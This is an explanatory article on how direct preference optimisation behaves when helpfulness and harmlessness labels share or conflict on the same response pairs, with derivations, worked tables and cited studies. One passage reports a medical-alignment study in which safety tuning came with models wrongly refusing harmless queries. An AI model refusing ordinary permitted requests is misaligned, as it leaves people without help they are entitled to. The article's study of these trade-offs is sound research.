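# Teaching two objectives with the same preference pair in direct preference optimisation

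## Preference pairs, DPO and two objectives

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains language models on comparisons. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is still in use. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on training after pretraining, lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the open models of 2025 that went through a DPO stage, though Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one.

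Marking one response as better requires a standard. A response can be more helpful than the other but also more dangerous, or shorter but less accurate. Developers usually care about several such standards, or objectives, and often use the same collection of response pairs for all of them. We start with the loss for a single objective, which we need to work out what a model can learn from a pair when two objectives rank its responses differently.

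### From a comparison to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses a and b, and a label showing which response is preferred. Papers often call the preferred response "chosen" or "winning" and the other "rejected" or "losing" (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The label is the same whether the preference is slight or strong.

Learning from such labels takes an assumption about how they arise. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a number, the reward r, and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

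P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 2 in reward gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to the labels. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-reward responses, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training, usually taken after supervised fine-tuning (ordinary training on example answers). Developers add the penalty because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to the labelled text it was trained on, and a language model that moves too far from the reference can get high rewards for bad answers.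 A number called β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on the fact that this penalised problem has an exact solution. For a given reward, the best model π gives each response y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference model and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for the prompt sum to 1. (The prompt x belongs in every term; leaving it out makes the formulas easier to read.) Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response. Solving the equation for the reward, however, gives

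r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. The term β log Z is the same for a and for b, so it cancels. What remains is the margin:

u = β log [π(a) / π_ref(a)] − β log [π(b) / π_ref(b)]

In words, u is β times the gain in log-probability of a over the reference model, minus the same gain for b. The DPO loss for a pair whose label prefers a is

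L = −log σ(u)

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the observed label. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. If the label prefers b, the loss is −log σ(−u). Most papers compute the margin as preferred minus rejected, so that its sign depends on the label. Once a pair has two labels it is easier to count from the side of a every time, because then one number serves both objectives.

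The margin u measures change from the reference model, though it is easy to misread as a ranking of the two responses. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so u is 0 on every pair, even if one response is much more probable than the other. Later, u can be positive while b is still the more probable response.

The size of the change behind a given margin depends on β. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for one summarisation task. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2 means that the log-probability of a has risen by 20 relative to that of b, which multiplies the odds of a against b by about 485 million. The factor is so large because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens (word fragments). Spread over a response of 200 tokens, the change is roughly 10% per token. At β = 0.5, the same margin needs a rise of only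 4, a factor of about 55. With a larger β, the model therefore reaches the same loss while staying closer to the reference.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, use the reference model in three ways: every training run starts from it, the loss measures drift against it, and its scores are the baseline for judging the trained models. They made the reference model for their main experiments by fine-tuning on the responses labelled more helpful, without using the second objective's labels, so a reference model may not be neutral between the objectives trained afterwards.

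### What one training step does

Training changes the model's parameters in small steps against the gradient of the loss, that is, against the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −(1 − σ(u)), which equals −σ(−u). By the chain rule, the gradient for a label that prefers a is

∇L = −σ(−u) · ∇u, with ∇u = β [∇log π(a) − ∇log π(b)]

The reference model is frozen, so its gradient is zero and it does not appear in ∇u. A step against ∇L moves the parameters along ∇u, which raises the log-probability of a relative to that of b. The factor σ(−u) lies between 0 and 1 and affects only the size of the step.

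| Margin u | Probability of the label, σ(u) | Loss | Factor σ(−u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The push shrinks about 28-fold as the margin rises from 0 to 4, so DPO largely stops working on pairs that the model has already learned. On a pair with a margin of −2, where training has so far gone the wrong way, the factor is 0.88. DPO needs this factor. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the other without it, the model degenerated, and some of its summaries consisted mostly of the word "when".

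The direction ∇u depends on the two responses and the current parameters. For given parameters, it is the same whatever the label and the progress made so far. A label that prefers b gives the gradient +σ(u) · ∇u, which reverses the direction of the step, so the label on a pair can only determine which way the parameters move along a single line.

Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, point out that at the first step, when every margin is 0, the learning signal has the same size on all pairs, β/2 (the factor of one half times the β inside ∇u). The factor therefore gives no objective an initial advantage, and any early advantage has to come from the responses themselves or from how many labels point each way.

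### One question, two standards

Suppose a user writes, "The painkiller my doctor prescribed has stopped working. How far can I raise the dose?" Response a gives amounts, intervals and a schedule for increasing the dose. Response b explains why raising the dose without medical advice is dangerous, lists the warning signs of an overdose, and tells the user to call the doctor or a pharmacist. A judge of helpfulness may well prefer a because it answers the question, while a judge of harmlessness prefers b.

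Both judges have a point. *MedHarm*, a benchmark of high-risk medical questions from *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), gives each question an expected safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful details or redirecting the user with a caution. But caution is unhelpful when it spreads to ordinary questions. In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025), Nghiem, Panda and colleagues refined four models with DPO and a related method. They improved safety metrics for detecting harmful queries by up to 42%, but found trade-offs between safety and wrongly refusing harmless queries.

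A developer can record the two judgements on the painkiller pair in two ways. With separate labels, the pair is marked "a" for helpfulness and "b" for harmlessness, and it yields two DPO losses on the same margin, −log σ(u) and −log σ(−u). With one overall label, an annotator weighs everything and gives one verdict, say "b". The pair then yields only −log σ(−u), and the data no longer shows that a was the more helpful response.

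In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) released 166,800 preference annotations, labelling shared question-answer pairs in both ways, which they call "dual preference" and "single preference". Separate labels seem easier to give consistently. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) found that annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but 61.65% when they had to give one verdict for both. An overall label can also arise unintentionally. Liu and Yan study datasets with an ordinary preference label in which each response also has a separate score for length, correctness or safety. The label was not meant to cover that second criterion, but training on it with DPO still changes the model's behaviour on that criterion.

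DPO does not require the two objectives to share responses. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) describes how the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 160,000 samples, came from open-ended conversations, and the harmlessness part from deliberate attempts to draw out harmful responses. But according to Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, datasets frequently keep the same prompts and responses for every objective and vary only the labels, because this "simplifies the annotation process". Dai and colleagues, for example, had annotators mark each response as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then rank the same two responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Adding an objective to this procedure means asking more questions about the same two responses, but does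 not require new responses.

### Conflict, domination, reversal and the Pareto front

The painkiller pair is a conflicting pair because each response is better on one of the two objectives. Dai and colleagues give a starker example, in which a user asks how to become a serial killer. The full, well-structured answer is rated more helpful, and the refusal is rated more harmless. In an agreeing pair, the same response is better on both objectives. The painkiller pair would be an agreeing pair if a were a careless line telling the user to double the dose and see what happens, since b would then be better on both.

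The conflict rate of a dataset is the share of conflicting pairs among all pairs with labels for both objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez drop ties before they count. Researchers have measured rates from a few per cent to well over half. For pairs with one overall label, Liu and Yan call a pair a conflict pair if the preferred response scores worse than the other on the second criterion, and a matching pair otherwise. A conflict doesn't imply a mistake under either definition, and both labels on the painkiller pair, for example, are right.

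Conflict is a property of pairs. What training does to an objective is a property of the whole model, and researchers measure it on responses that the model writes to new prompts. Imagine four models, all trained from one reference model, with invented scores out of 10 (higher harmlessness means safer):

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| P | 8.0 | 5.1 |
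| Q | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| R | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| S | 6.0 | 6.5 |

Model P is a case of domination. Nearly all of its learning went to helpfulness, and it is about as harmless as before. Its answer about the painkiller is clearer than the reference model's but carries the same risks. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe one way this can happen in their work on image generators, *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*. In what they call gradient domination, objectives that are easy to learn suppress the learning signal of harder ones.

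Model Q shows reversal, meaning that training made it less harmless than the reference model. Q gives a dosing schedule where the reference model would have hesitated. Liu and Yan's term "constraint drift" covers this kind of reversal, in which the second criterion gets worse while the model learns the preference.

Reversals in real training runs are harder to interpret than those in invented examples. Tsoi and Dönmez used a variant of DPO to train models for helpfulness and one other objective. On HelpSteer, a dataset with human scores, one model improved on both helpfulness, from 0.621 to 0.702, and correctness, from 0.636 to 0.706. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 gave the scores, every model ended below the reference model on truthfulness, which is reversal by definition. But the UltraFeedback models had also begun to write very long, repetitive answers, averaging up to about 970 words.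 Suppressing the repetition raised the scores for both objectives by 0.10 to 0.15, so at least part of the apparent reversal was a change in length and style that lowered the scoring model's ratings.

The Pareto front is the set of trade-offs at which no objective can improve without another getting worse. A developer who trains one model for each weighting of the objectives hopes to come close to it. Among the models in the table, P, Q and R form the front, and S is not on it because R beats S on both objectives. A model on the front can still show reversal. Q is on the front because no other model in the table is as helpful, but it is less safe than the model that training started from.

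## Two labels on one pair: how the gradients add or cancel

A single preference pair is enough to show where such trade-offs come from. In the painkiller pair, response a is the dosing schedule and response b is the warning. Helpfulness is objective 1 and harmlessness is objective 2. Each has its own label and its own DPO loss, L1 and L2, and both losses are functions of the shared margin u.

### Both gradients lie on one line

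Let v = ∇u be the direction in which the margin rises fastest. A label only determines whether a step goes along v or against it, so the steps from two labels point in either the same direction or opposite directions (derived here from the DPO gradient).

If both objectives prefer a:

∇L1 = −σ(−u) · v and ∇L2 = −σ(−u) · v

If objective 1 prefers a and objective 2 prefers b:

∇L1 = −σ(−u) · v and ∇L2 = +σ(u) · v

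On the agreeing pair, the two gradients are equal. The weighted DPO loss multiplies them by w1 and w2, which add to 1, so the result is the gradient of ordinary DPO with one label, whatever the weights are. Changing the helpfulness weight from 0.8 to 0.3 therefore changes the training signal only on the conflicting pairs.

On the conflicting pair, the gradients point in opposite directions. Their lengths add up to the length of v, because σ(u) + σ(−u) = 1. At the start of training, each is half the length of v. As u rises, the gradient favouring a shrinks and the one favouring b grows, since DPO gives the largest gradients to labels that the model gets wrong.

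*Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) states a closely related lemma for methods that add a margin term to the DPO loss. In these methods, the gradient for one objective and the extra gradient from a second objective do not oppose each other if and only if the preferred response is better on both objectives. This condition concerns only the sign of the gradients' dot product, so the gradients can conflict partly. In the weighted DPO loss, the angle between the two gradients from a shared pair is either 0 or 180 degrees, so partial conflict is impossible.

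No step can improve both objectives on a conflicting pair. The gradients show this for small steps, but it holds for steps of any size because L1 falls only when u rises and L2 falls only when u falls. Any step that lowers one loss therefore raises the other. This is also true for optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale the gradient separately for each parameter and so don't step exactly along v.

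Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, warn that with opposing gradients there "may exist no update direction" that improves all objectives. On a single conflicting pair, no such direction exists. They call a setting of the parameters Pareto-critical if no direction lowers every loss at once, or equivalently if some weighted average of the gradients is zero. For the painkiller pair, weighting ∇L1 by σ(u) and ∇L2 by σ(−u) always gives zero. Every setting of the parameters is therefore Pareto-critical for this pair, including the reference model before training (derived here), so a method that corrects the gradients cannot find a direction that lowers both losses.

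However, the vector v is specific to one pair. Other pairs have different vectors, so the average gradients of two objectives over a dataset need not point in opposite directions, and a step may well lower both average losses. How often this is possible depends on the share of conflicting pairs.

### Where the weighted loss settles

If every step on the painkiller pair helps one objective and hurts the other, the weights have to decide how far training goes. The weighted DPO loss for the pair is

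L = w1·L1 + w2·L2 = −w1 log σ(u) − w2 log σ(−u)

Its derivative with respect to u is −w1·σ(−u) + w2·σ(u). Replacing σ(−u) by 1 − σ(u) and using w1 + w2 = 1 gives (derived here)

dL/du = σ(u) − w1

Training raises u as long as σ(u) is below w1 and lowers it when σ(u) is above. The two pushes balance when σ(u) = w1, which means

u = ln(w1/w2)

The second derivative, σ(u)·σ(−u), is positive everywhere, so this is the only minimum. Suppose the developer gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2:

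| Margin u | Push towards a, 0.8·σ(−u) | Push towards b, 0.2·σ(u) | Net push towards a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.302 | 0.124 | 0.178 |
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.146 | 0.069 |
| 1.386 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.176 | −0.081 |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.191 | −0.153 |

The pair settles at u = ln 4 = 1.386. The helpfulness loss falls from 0.693 to 0.223, the harmlessness loss rises from 0.693 to 1.609, and the weighted total falls from 0.693 to 0.500. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the trained model assigns a probability of 80% to the helpfulness label and 20% to the harmlessness label. Both started at 50%.

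On this pair, harmlessness ends up worse than it was before training, so a weight of 0.2 doesn't give it a fifth of the learning. The same happens to the objective with the smaller weight on any conflicting pair. The smaller weight limits how far training can favour the other objective. With a harmlessness weight of 0, the derivative would be −σ(−u), which is never zero, and u would keep rising for as long as training lasted.

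The model's preference can change a lot before it reaches the limit. Dividing u by β gives the change in the log-probability of a relative to b, which is 13.86 at β = 0.1. The odds of the dosing schedule against the warning have then grown by a factor of 4^10, or about 1.05 million. At β = 0.5 the factor is only 16. The general formula for the factor is (w1/w2)^(1/β). At β = 0.1, even a mild preference for helpfulness, 0.6 against 0.4, multiplies the odds by 58, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 multiply them by about 3.5 billion.

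With equal weights on a conflicting pair, the resting point is u = 0, where training starts. The two gradients cancel at the first step, so the model learns nothing from the pair about either objective. Keeping the pair still differs from deleting it, because if training on other pairs pushes its margin up to 1, the derivative becomes 0.23 and the pair pulls the margin back towards 0. This holds the odds between a and b where the reference model had them.

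A developer can end up with equal weights without choosing them. If they merge a helpfulness dataset and a harmlessness dataset that contain the same responses, the painkiller pair appears in the training data twice, once in each order. The average loss over the two copies is the weighted loss with w1 = w2 = 0.5. Similarly, four copies that prefer a and one that prefers b give weights of 0.8 and 0.2, although individual training steps then push in opposite directions depending on which response the copy prefers.

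Real runs may stop well short of the resting point because they usually visit each pair only a few times. The current documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of a widely used training library, gives defaults of three passes over the data and a learning rate of one millionth. Other pairs also move u, because all pairs update the same parameters. ln(w1/w2) is therefore best read as the value towards which a conflicting pair pulls u, whether u is above or below it.

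### The two losses are not negatives of each other

Li and colleagues treat the weighted DPO loss as a naive baseline and explain its difficulty in one equation. With conflicting labels, they write, L1 = −L2, so the two losses pull the optimisation in opposite directions. They are right about the directions, but the equation can't be literally true, because a DPO loss is the negative logarithm of a probability below 1 and is always positive. Since σ(u)/σ(−u) = e^u, the exact relation is (derived here)

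L1 − L2 = −log σ(u) + log σ(−u) = −u

The numbers above fit this. Both losses start at 0.693 and reach 0.223 and 1.609 at the resting point, a difference of 1.386. The gradients are exact negatives of each other only at u = 0.

The weights do more than scale the loss because L1 is not equal to −L2. If it were, the weighted loss would be (w1 − w2)·L1. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 that is 0.6·L1, the ordinary DPO loss for helpfulness with a smaller step size. The margin would rise without limit whether w1 was 0.6 or 0.9, only at a different speed. At equal weights the loss would be 0 for every u, so it would not pull a drifting margin back.

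Substituting the correct relation, L2 = L1 + u, gives

L = L1 + w2·u

So on a conflicting pair, the weighted loss is the ordinary DPO loss for objective 1 plus a penalty proportional to the margin. The slope of L1 shrinks as the model learns the label, while the slope of the penalty stays at w2. Once the slope of L1 shrinks to w2 in magnitude, u stops rising, which is why it settles at a finite value. A developer who trains several models with different weights to trace a Pareto front depends on this, because u then stops at a different value for each weight.

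Li and colleagues' experiments, which vary the proportion of conflicting pairs, don't depend on the equation. Neither does their remedy of generating new responses that beat both of the old ones.

### The same loss under another name

The weighted loss on a conflicting pair was already in use for a different purpose. Label smoothing is a standard technique for training classifiers on labels that may be wrong. Instead of treating a label as certain, the developer treats it as, say, 90% likely to be right. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, applied the idea to preference pairs in 2023 and called the result conservative DPO, or cDPO. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit the method to Mitchell and write its loss as

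(1 − ε) · (DPO loss for the label as given) + ε · (DPO loss for the opposite label)

where ε, a number below one half, is the assumed probability that someone recorded the label the wrong way round. Setting ε = w2 turns this, term by term, into the weighted DPO loss on a conflicting pair. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are the same as training on the helpfulness label alone with 20% smoothing.

The published gradients match as well. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the factor in the cDPO gradient is the ordinary DPO factor minus ε, which is σ(−u) − w2 in the notation used here. The subtracted w2 is the constant penalty from L1 + w2·u. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, obtain the factor 1 − p − α, where p is the probability that the model gives to the label and α is the amount of smoothing. This factor reaches zero at p = 1 − α, so with α = 0.2 training stops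 raising the label's probability at 80%.

Over a whole dataset, though, cDPO smooths every pair, whereas the weighted DPO loss smooths only pairs whose two labels disagree. If helpfulness has the larger weight, weighted training is the same as ordinary DPO on the helpfulness labels, with smoothing of w2 on the pairs where harmlessness disagrees (derived here). The harmlessness labels only determine which pairs are smoothed.

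Chowdhury and colleagues also measured how smoothing affects performance. They trained on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and compared each model's answers with the dataset's preferred responses. For Llama-2-7B, ordinary DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 45.78%, and cDPO with ε = 0.1 improved it by 39.16%. For the smaller GPT-2-large, the figures were 22.20% and 18.34%. One would expect a weaker result from a loss that stops raising the preference probability at 90%, but the test used a single overall win rate, so it can't show how much smoothing would have helped a second objective.

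The formula is the same, but the opposite label in cDPO stands for a mistake, while both labels on the painkiller pair are right. Robust DPO, Chowdhury and colleagues' own method, subtracts the loss for the opposite label where cDPO adds it, and divides the result by 1 − 2ε, so that the effect of wrong labels cancels on average. The factor in the gradient becomes σ(−u) + ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.2 the extra term is one third, so the push towards a never drops below one third and there is no resting point. Robust DPO did better than ordinary DPO in the experiment above, with 51.20% for Llama-2-7B. But a developer who took the harmlessness labels for noise and used this loss on the helpfulness labels would push against harmlessness harder than if they had ignored the harmlessness labels.

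People can also disagree within one objective. Suppose that 90% of annotators find a more helpful and 30% find it more harmless. Call these shares q1 and q2. Averaged over annotators, the derivative of the weighted loss is (derived here)

dL/du = σ(u) − (w1·q1 + w2·q2)

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the target probability is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78, and the margin settles at 1.27. When both labels are certain, the target is 1 on an agreeing pair and w1 on a conflicting pair, as in the earlier cases. A single objective on which 78% of annotators prefer a would also give a target of 0.78, and the model would learn the same thing from it.

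Developers should check how their software implements smoothing. Hugging Face's documentation for release 0.9.4 says the `label_smoothing` argument switches DPO to the conservative loss, while the newer documentation describes the argument only for robust DPO and EXO. The newer documentation also describes a way to combine several losses with weights, but this applies different loss functions to the same preferred and rejected responses. So using two labels per pair requires either custom code or repeated copies of the pair.

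### What changes with IPO or another loss

The two gradients share a line even without DPO's logarithm. Suppose that, for some function f, the loss is f(u) when the label prefers a and f(−u) when it prefers b. The gradients are then f′(u)·v and −f′(−u)·v, again multiples of v. *Generalized Preference Optimization*, by Tang, Guo and colleagues, describes a family of losses built from convex functions that includes DPO, IPO and SLiC. *C-3DPO* (2025) similarly unifies preference losses by treating preference training as classification, in which particular choices of label and loss function give DPO or IPO. Within such a family, the choice of f determines where a conflicting pair settles.

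IPO replaces the logarithm with a squared error, partly to stop the model from overfitting to its labels. Chowdhury and colleagues give the loss as (u − ½)², so the target margin is one half even when there is no conflict. On a conflicting pair, the weighted loss is w1·(u − ½)² + w2·(u + ½)², which has its minimum at u = w1 − ½ (derived here). Raising w1 by 0.1 therefore raises the margin at the minimum by 0.1. With DPO, the same change in weight moves the minimum only a little near equal weights and a great deal near the extremes.

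SLiC uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), together with a regularisation term. Leaving that term aside, the losses for two conflicting labels add up to 2 whenever u lies between −1 and 1. Here Li and colleagues' equation is right apart from a constant, and the consequences described above do appear, up to the edge of that range. Any majority, however small, drives the margin all the way to 1. The weights act as a switch:

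| Weight w1 | DPO settles at | IPO settles at | Hinge loss settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | anywhere from −1 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.386 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 1 (or an agreeing pair) | no limit | 0.5 | any value from 1 up |

The columns show how each loss responds to the weights. They don't reliably show which loss trains more strongly, because developers choose β separately for each loss.

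Another alternative keeps the logarithm but changes how the label enters the loss. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (Furuta, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses probabilities as labels and replaces each response's likelihood in the DPO loss with a geometric average of the model's likelihoods, weighted by those labels. If p is the probability that a is better, this multiplies the margin by 2p − 1, and the loss becomes −log σ((2p − 1)·u). With w1 in place of p, a conflicting pair with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has the loss −log σ(0.6·u). Its gradient starts weaker than an agreeing pair's but never reaches zero, so the margin has no finite resting point. At equal weights the loss is constant, and the anchor disappears too.

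The two gradients lie on the same line unless the loss treats the two responses separately. A common way to do this is to add an ordinary fine-tuning term for the preferred response, which Hugging Face's trainer supports. Helpfulness then contributes −log π(a) and harmlessness −log π(b). The gradients of these terms need not be opposed, because a model can make both responses more probable by taking probability away from all the others. The two labels still push the margin in opposite directions, but on the painkiller question, the added terms could make both the dosing schedule and the warning more likely than before, in separate answers.

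## One overall label for two objectives: how one is learned backwards or not at all

When annotators give each pair only one overall label, they may prefer a response because it is more truthful, more cautious, more polite or shorter, but the label doesn't record the reason (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026, *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*). DPO then reinforces the whole preferred response, including any ways in which it was worse than the rejected one.

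### How a summed score picks the label

Jang and colleagues analyse this case for image generators, and the algebra is the same for text. They write the overall reward as a weighted sum of the rewards on the separate objectives. For two objectives, let d1 and d2 be the reward gaps, meaning the reward of a minus the reward of b on each objective. The Bradley-Terry model then gives

P(a preferred to b) = σ(w1·d1 + w2·d2)

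If d1 is large enough, response a wins overall even though d2 is negative. Every step then raises u and moves the model towards the response that is worse on objective 2. Jang and colleagues call this a reward conflict.

Suppose a developer scores responses with two reward models, gives each score a weight of 0.5, and marks the response with the higher total as preferred (invented numbers):

| Helpfulness gap d1 | Harmlessness gap d2 | Weighted sum | Label | P(a) under Bradley-Terry |
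|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −1 | +1.0 | a | 0.73 |
| +3 | −2.8 | +0.1 | a | 0.52 |
| +1 | +1 | +1.0 | a | 0.73 |
| +1 | −3 | −1.0 | b | 0.27 |

The first three pairs get the same label and therefore the same loss. The pair with gaps of +3 and −2.8 is nearly a tie, but DPO pushes its margin up as hard as it does for the others, which trains the model against harmlessness. In the last row, the model learns helpfulness backwards instead.

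Having many annotators label each pair recovers some of the lost information if their choices vary as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. About 73% of them would then prefer a on the first pair, and u would settle at 1, the weighted sum of the gaps. But u would also settle at 1 on the third pair, where a is better on both objectives. More labels of this kind can therefore determine that sum but never the individual gaps (derived here).

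Applying the weights before labelling also affects how far the margin can rise. With a harmlessness weight of 0.2, the weighted DPO loss stops the margin of the painkiller pair at 1.386. If the developer instead uses the same weights to sum the scores, and a has the higher total, the pair gets one fixed label and nothing in its own loss stops the margin from rising.

Jang and colleagues looked for reward conflicts in Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of human choices between generated images. The correlation between the human choice and an automatic aesthetic score was 0.0097, so the overall label carried almost no information about aesthetics. They then measured how often the trained model's implied reward agreed with the aesthetic score on pairs where the human choice did not. This accuracy fell to 35% with standard DPO and to 30% with DPO trained only on conflicting pairs.

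These figures overstate the problem, because on conflicting pairs every correct answer about the human choice is a wrong answer about aesthetics. A model that had learned the human label perfectly would score 0%. The generated images are a better test. Standard DPO on an 18% sample of the data beat the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score in 62.6% of comparisons, and DPO on conflicting pairs alone did so in 57.0%. The model learned aesthetics backwards on the conflicting pairs, but the images as a whole still got slightly better. Using only conflicting pairs still lowered the average win rate over six metrics from 66.7% to 59.0%. As a remedy, Jang and colleagues propose Multi Reward Conditional DPO (MCDPO), which gives the model the win or loss on each objective as an extra input.

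### Domination without any conflict

An objective can also lose out when both objectives favour the same response. Take a model whose margin depends on just two features, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness:

u = θ1·f1 + θ2·f2

Here f1 and f2 are the differences between a and b on the two features. The learned weights, θ1 and θ2, start at 0 and absorb β. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use a linear model of this type to study what DPO learns from features that merely accompany the preferred response.

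Let every training pair have the features (4, 1). Response a is much more helpful than b and slightly safer, and the label is a. The gradient of the loss is −σ(−u)·(4, 1), so gradient descent moves the weights along (4, 1) at every step. They stay proportional to (4, 1) however long training lasts. Now test the model on a pair with features (−1, 3), where a is slightly less helpful but much safer:

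| Training margin u | Weights (θ1, θ2) | Factor σ(−u) | Margin on the test pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.235, 0.059) | 0.27 | −0.059 |
| 2 | (0.471, 0.118) | 0.12 | −0.118 |
| 4 | (0.941, 0.235) | 0.018 | −0.235 |

The test margin is negative, so the model favours the less safe response, and more training strengthens this preference. With equal weights on the two features, the margin would have been positive.

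This happens because both features share one margin. Helpfulness supplies 16/17 of the training margin of 4, and harmlessness supplies 1/17. If harmlessness were the only feature, θ2 would have to reach 4, 17 times its actual value of 0.235, to produce the same margin. At θ2 = 0.235, the factor would still be 0.44. With both features it is 0.018, because the helpfulness feature has already reduced the loss.

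Separate labels or different loss weights would not prevent this, since they change nothing on an agreeing pair. But the AdamW optimiser rescales each parameter's update separately, so in this example it would raise θ1 and θ2 about equally, and the test pair would be ranked correctly (derived here). Relying on this in a language model would be unwise, because no single parameter there corresponds to harmlessness.

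Experiments on language models show the difference in speed. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, used DPO to teach Llama-2-7B to answer "Yes" to statements that fit a given persona and "No" to statements that don't. They trained only the final layer. The loss fell faster for personas whose two kinds of statement lay further apart in the model's internal representations. When Im and Li trained two personas together, the model learned the one with the higher "priority level" faster. The priority level measures how far the first joint gradient step helps each behaviour. For two behaviours whose separations are 4 and 1 in unrelated directions, their formula gives priorities in the ratio 16 to 1 (derived here), the same as in the example above. However, each persona had its own statements, so the experiment shows that the harder behaviour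 is learned more slowly but doesn't show what happens when both behaviours depend on the same pairs.

Jang and colleagues trace gradient domination to two causes. If one objective makes the model confident about a pair, the common factor in every objective's gradient goes to zero. If the model separates the responses easily on one objective, that objective's gradient is larger and outweighs the others in the sum. They derived this for their own conditional loss, but the sum inside a single logistic function works the same way in the linear example.

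To counter it, they randomly switched off individual objectives during training. Without this step, the aesthetic win rate rose from 91.8% to 96.0%, while the win rate on CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 57.6% to 49.2%. Reducing how often the CLIP objective alone was switched off made almost no difference, which fits the idea that the easier objectives were crowding it out. But aesthetics and CLIP score are also slightly negatively correlated in the data (−0.07), so part of the fall may be an ordinary trade-off.

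More pairs with features (4, 1) would not help. Moya and colleagues describe two ways DPO comes to rely on a feature that should not matter. The feature can be more common in preferred responses, or it can be correlated with features that do matter. Both are properties of the distribution the pairs come from, so drawing more pairs from it doesn't remove them. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) adds that the first operates from the first gradient step.

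An exception occurs when annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with a reward that is linear in the relevant features. The gradient of the average loss is then zero at the true weights, so enough varied pairs would recover them (derived here). Labels from a fixed rule, such as "the higher total wins", don't meet this condition, because they never vary on a given pair.

### Length, style and ignored images

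Length is the best-documented example of an easy feature. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used two datasets in which the preferred responses were on average only 5% and 8% longer than the rejected ones. After DPO, the models wrote answers about twice as long on average, longer than both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. Smaller values of β gave longer answers. If a developer had also wanted brevity, the labels' slight preference for longer responses would have been enough to teach the model the opposite.

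Park and colleagues then added a length term inside the logistic function, which weakens the gradient when the preferred response is longer. Some models trained this way with a small β wrote answers as short as those of standard models trained with β = 0.5. At equal length, the length-regularised models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. So the pairs contained more information about quality than standard DPO could use without also making the answers longer.

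The labels may not be the only cause. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the optimisation is also sensitive to length, and reports that correcting for this made outputs 10–40% shorter and improved performance. Such sensitivity is plausible because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response contributes more terms to the gradient.

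Shortcuts can also come from the way developers make the pairs. One cheap method takes the preferred response from a larger model and the other from a smaller one, without any judge. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that a stylistic feature alone then predicts the label with accuracy

½ + ½·|p − q|

where p and q are the rates at which the two models use it. If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, checking for bullet points gives the right label 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models leaves this figure where it is.

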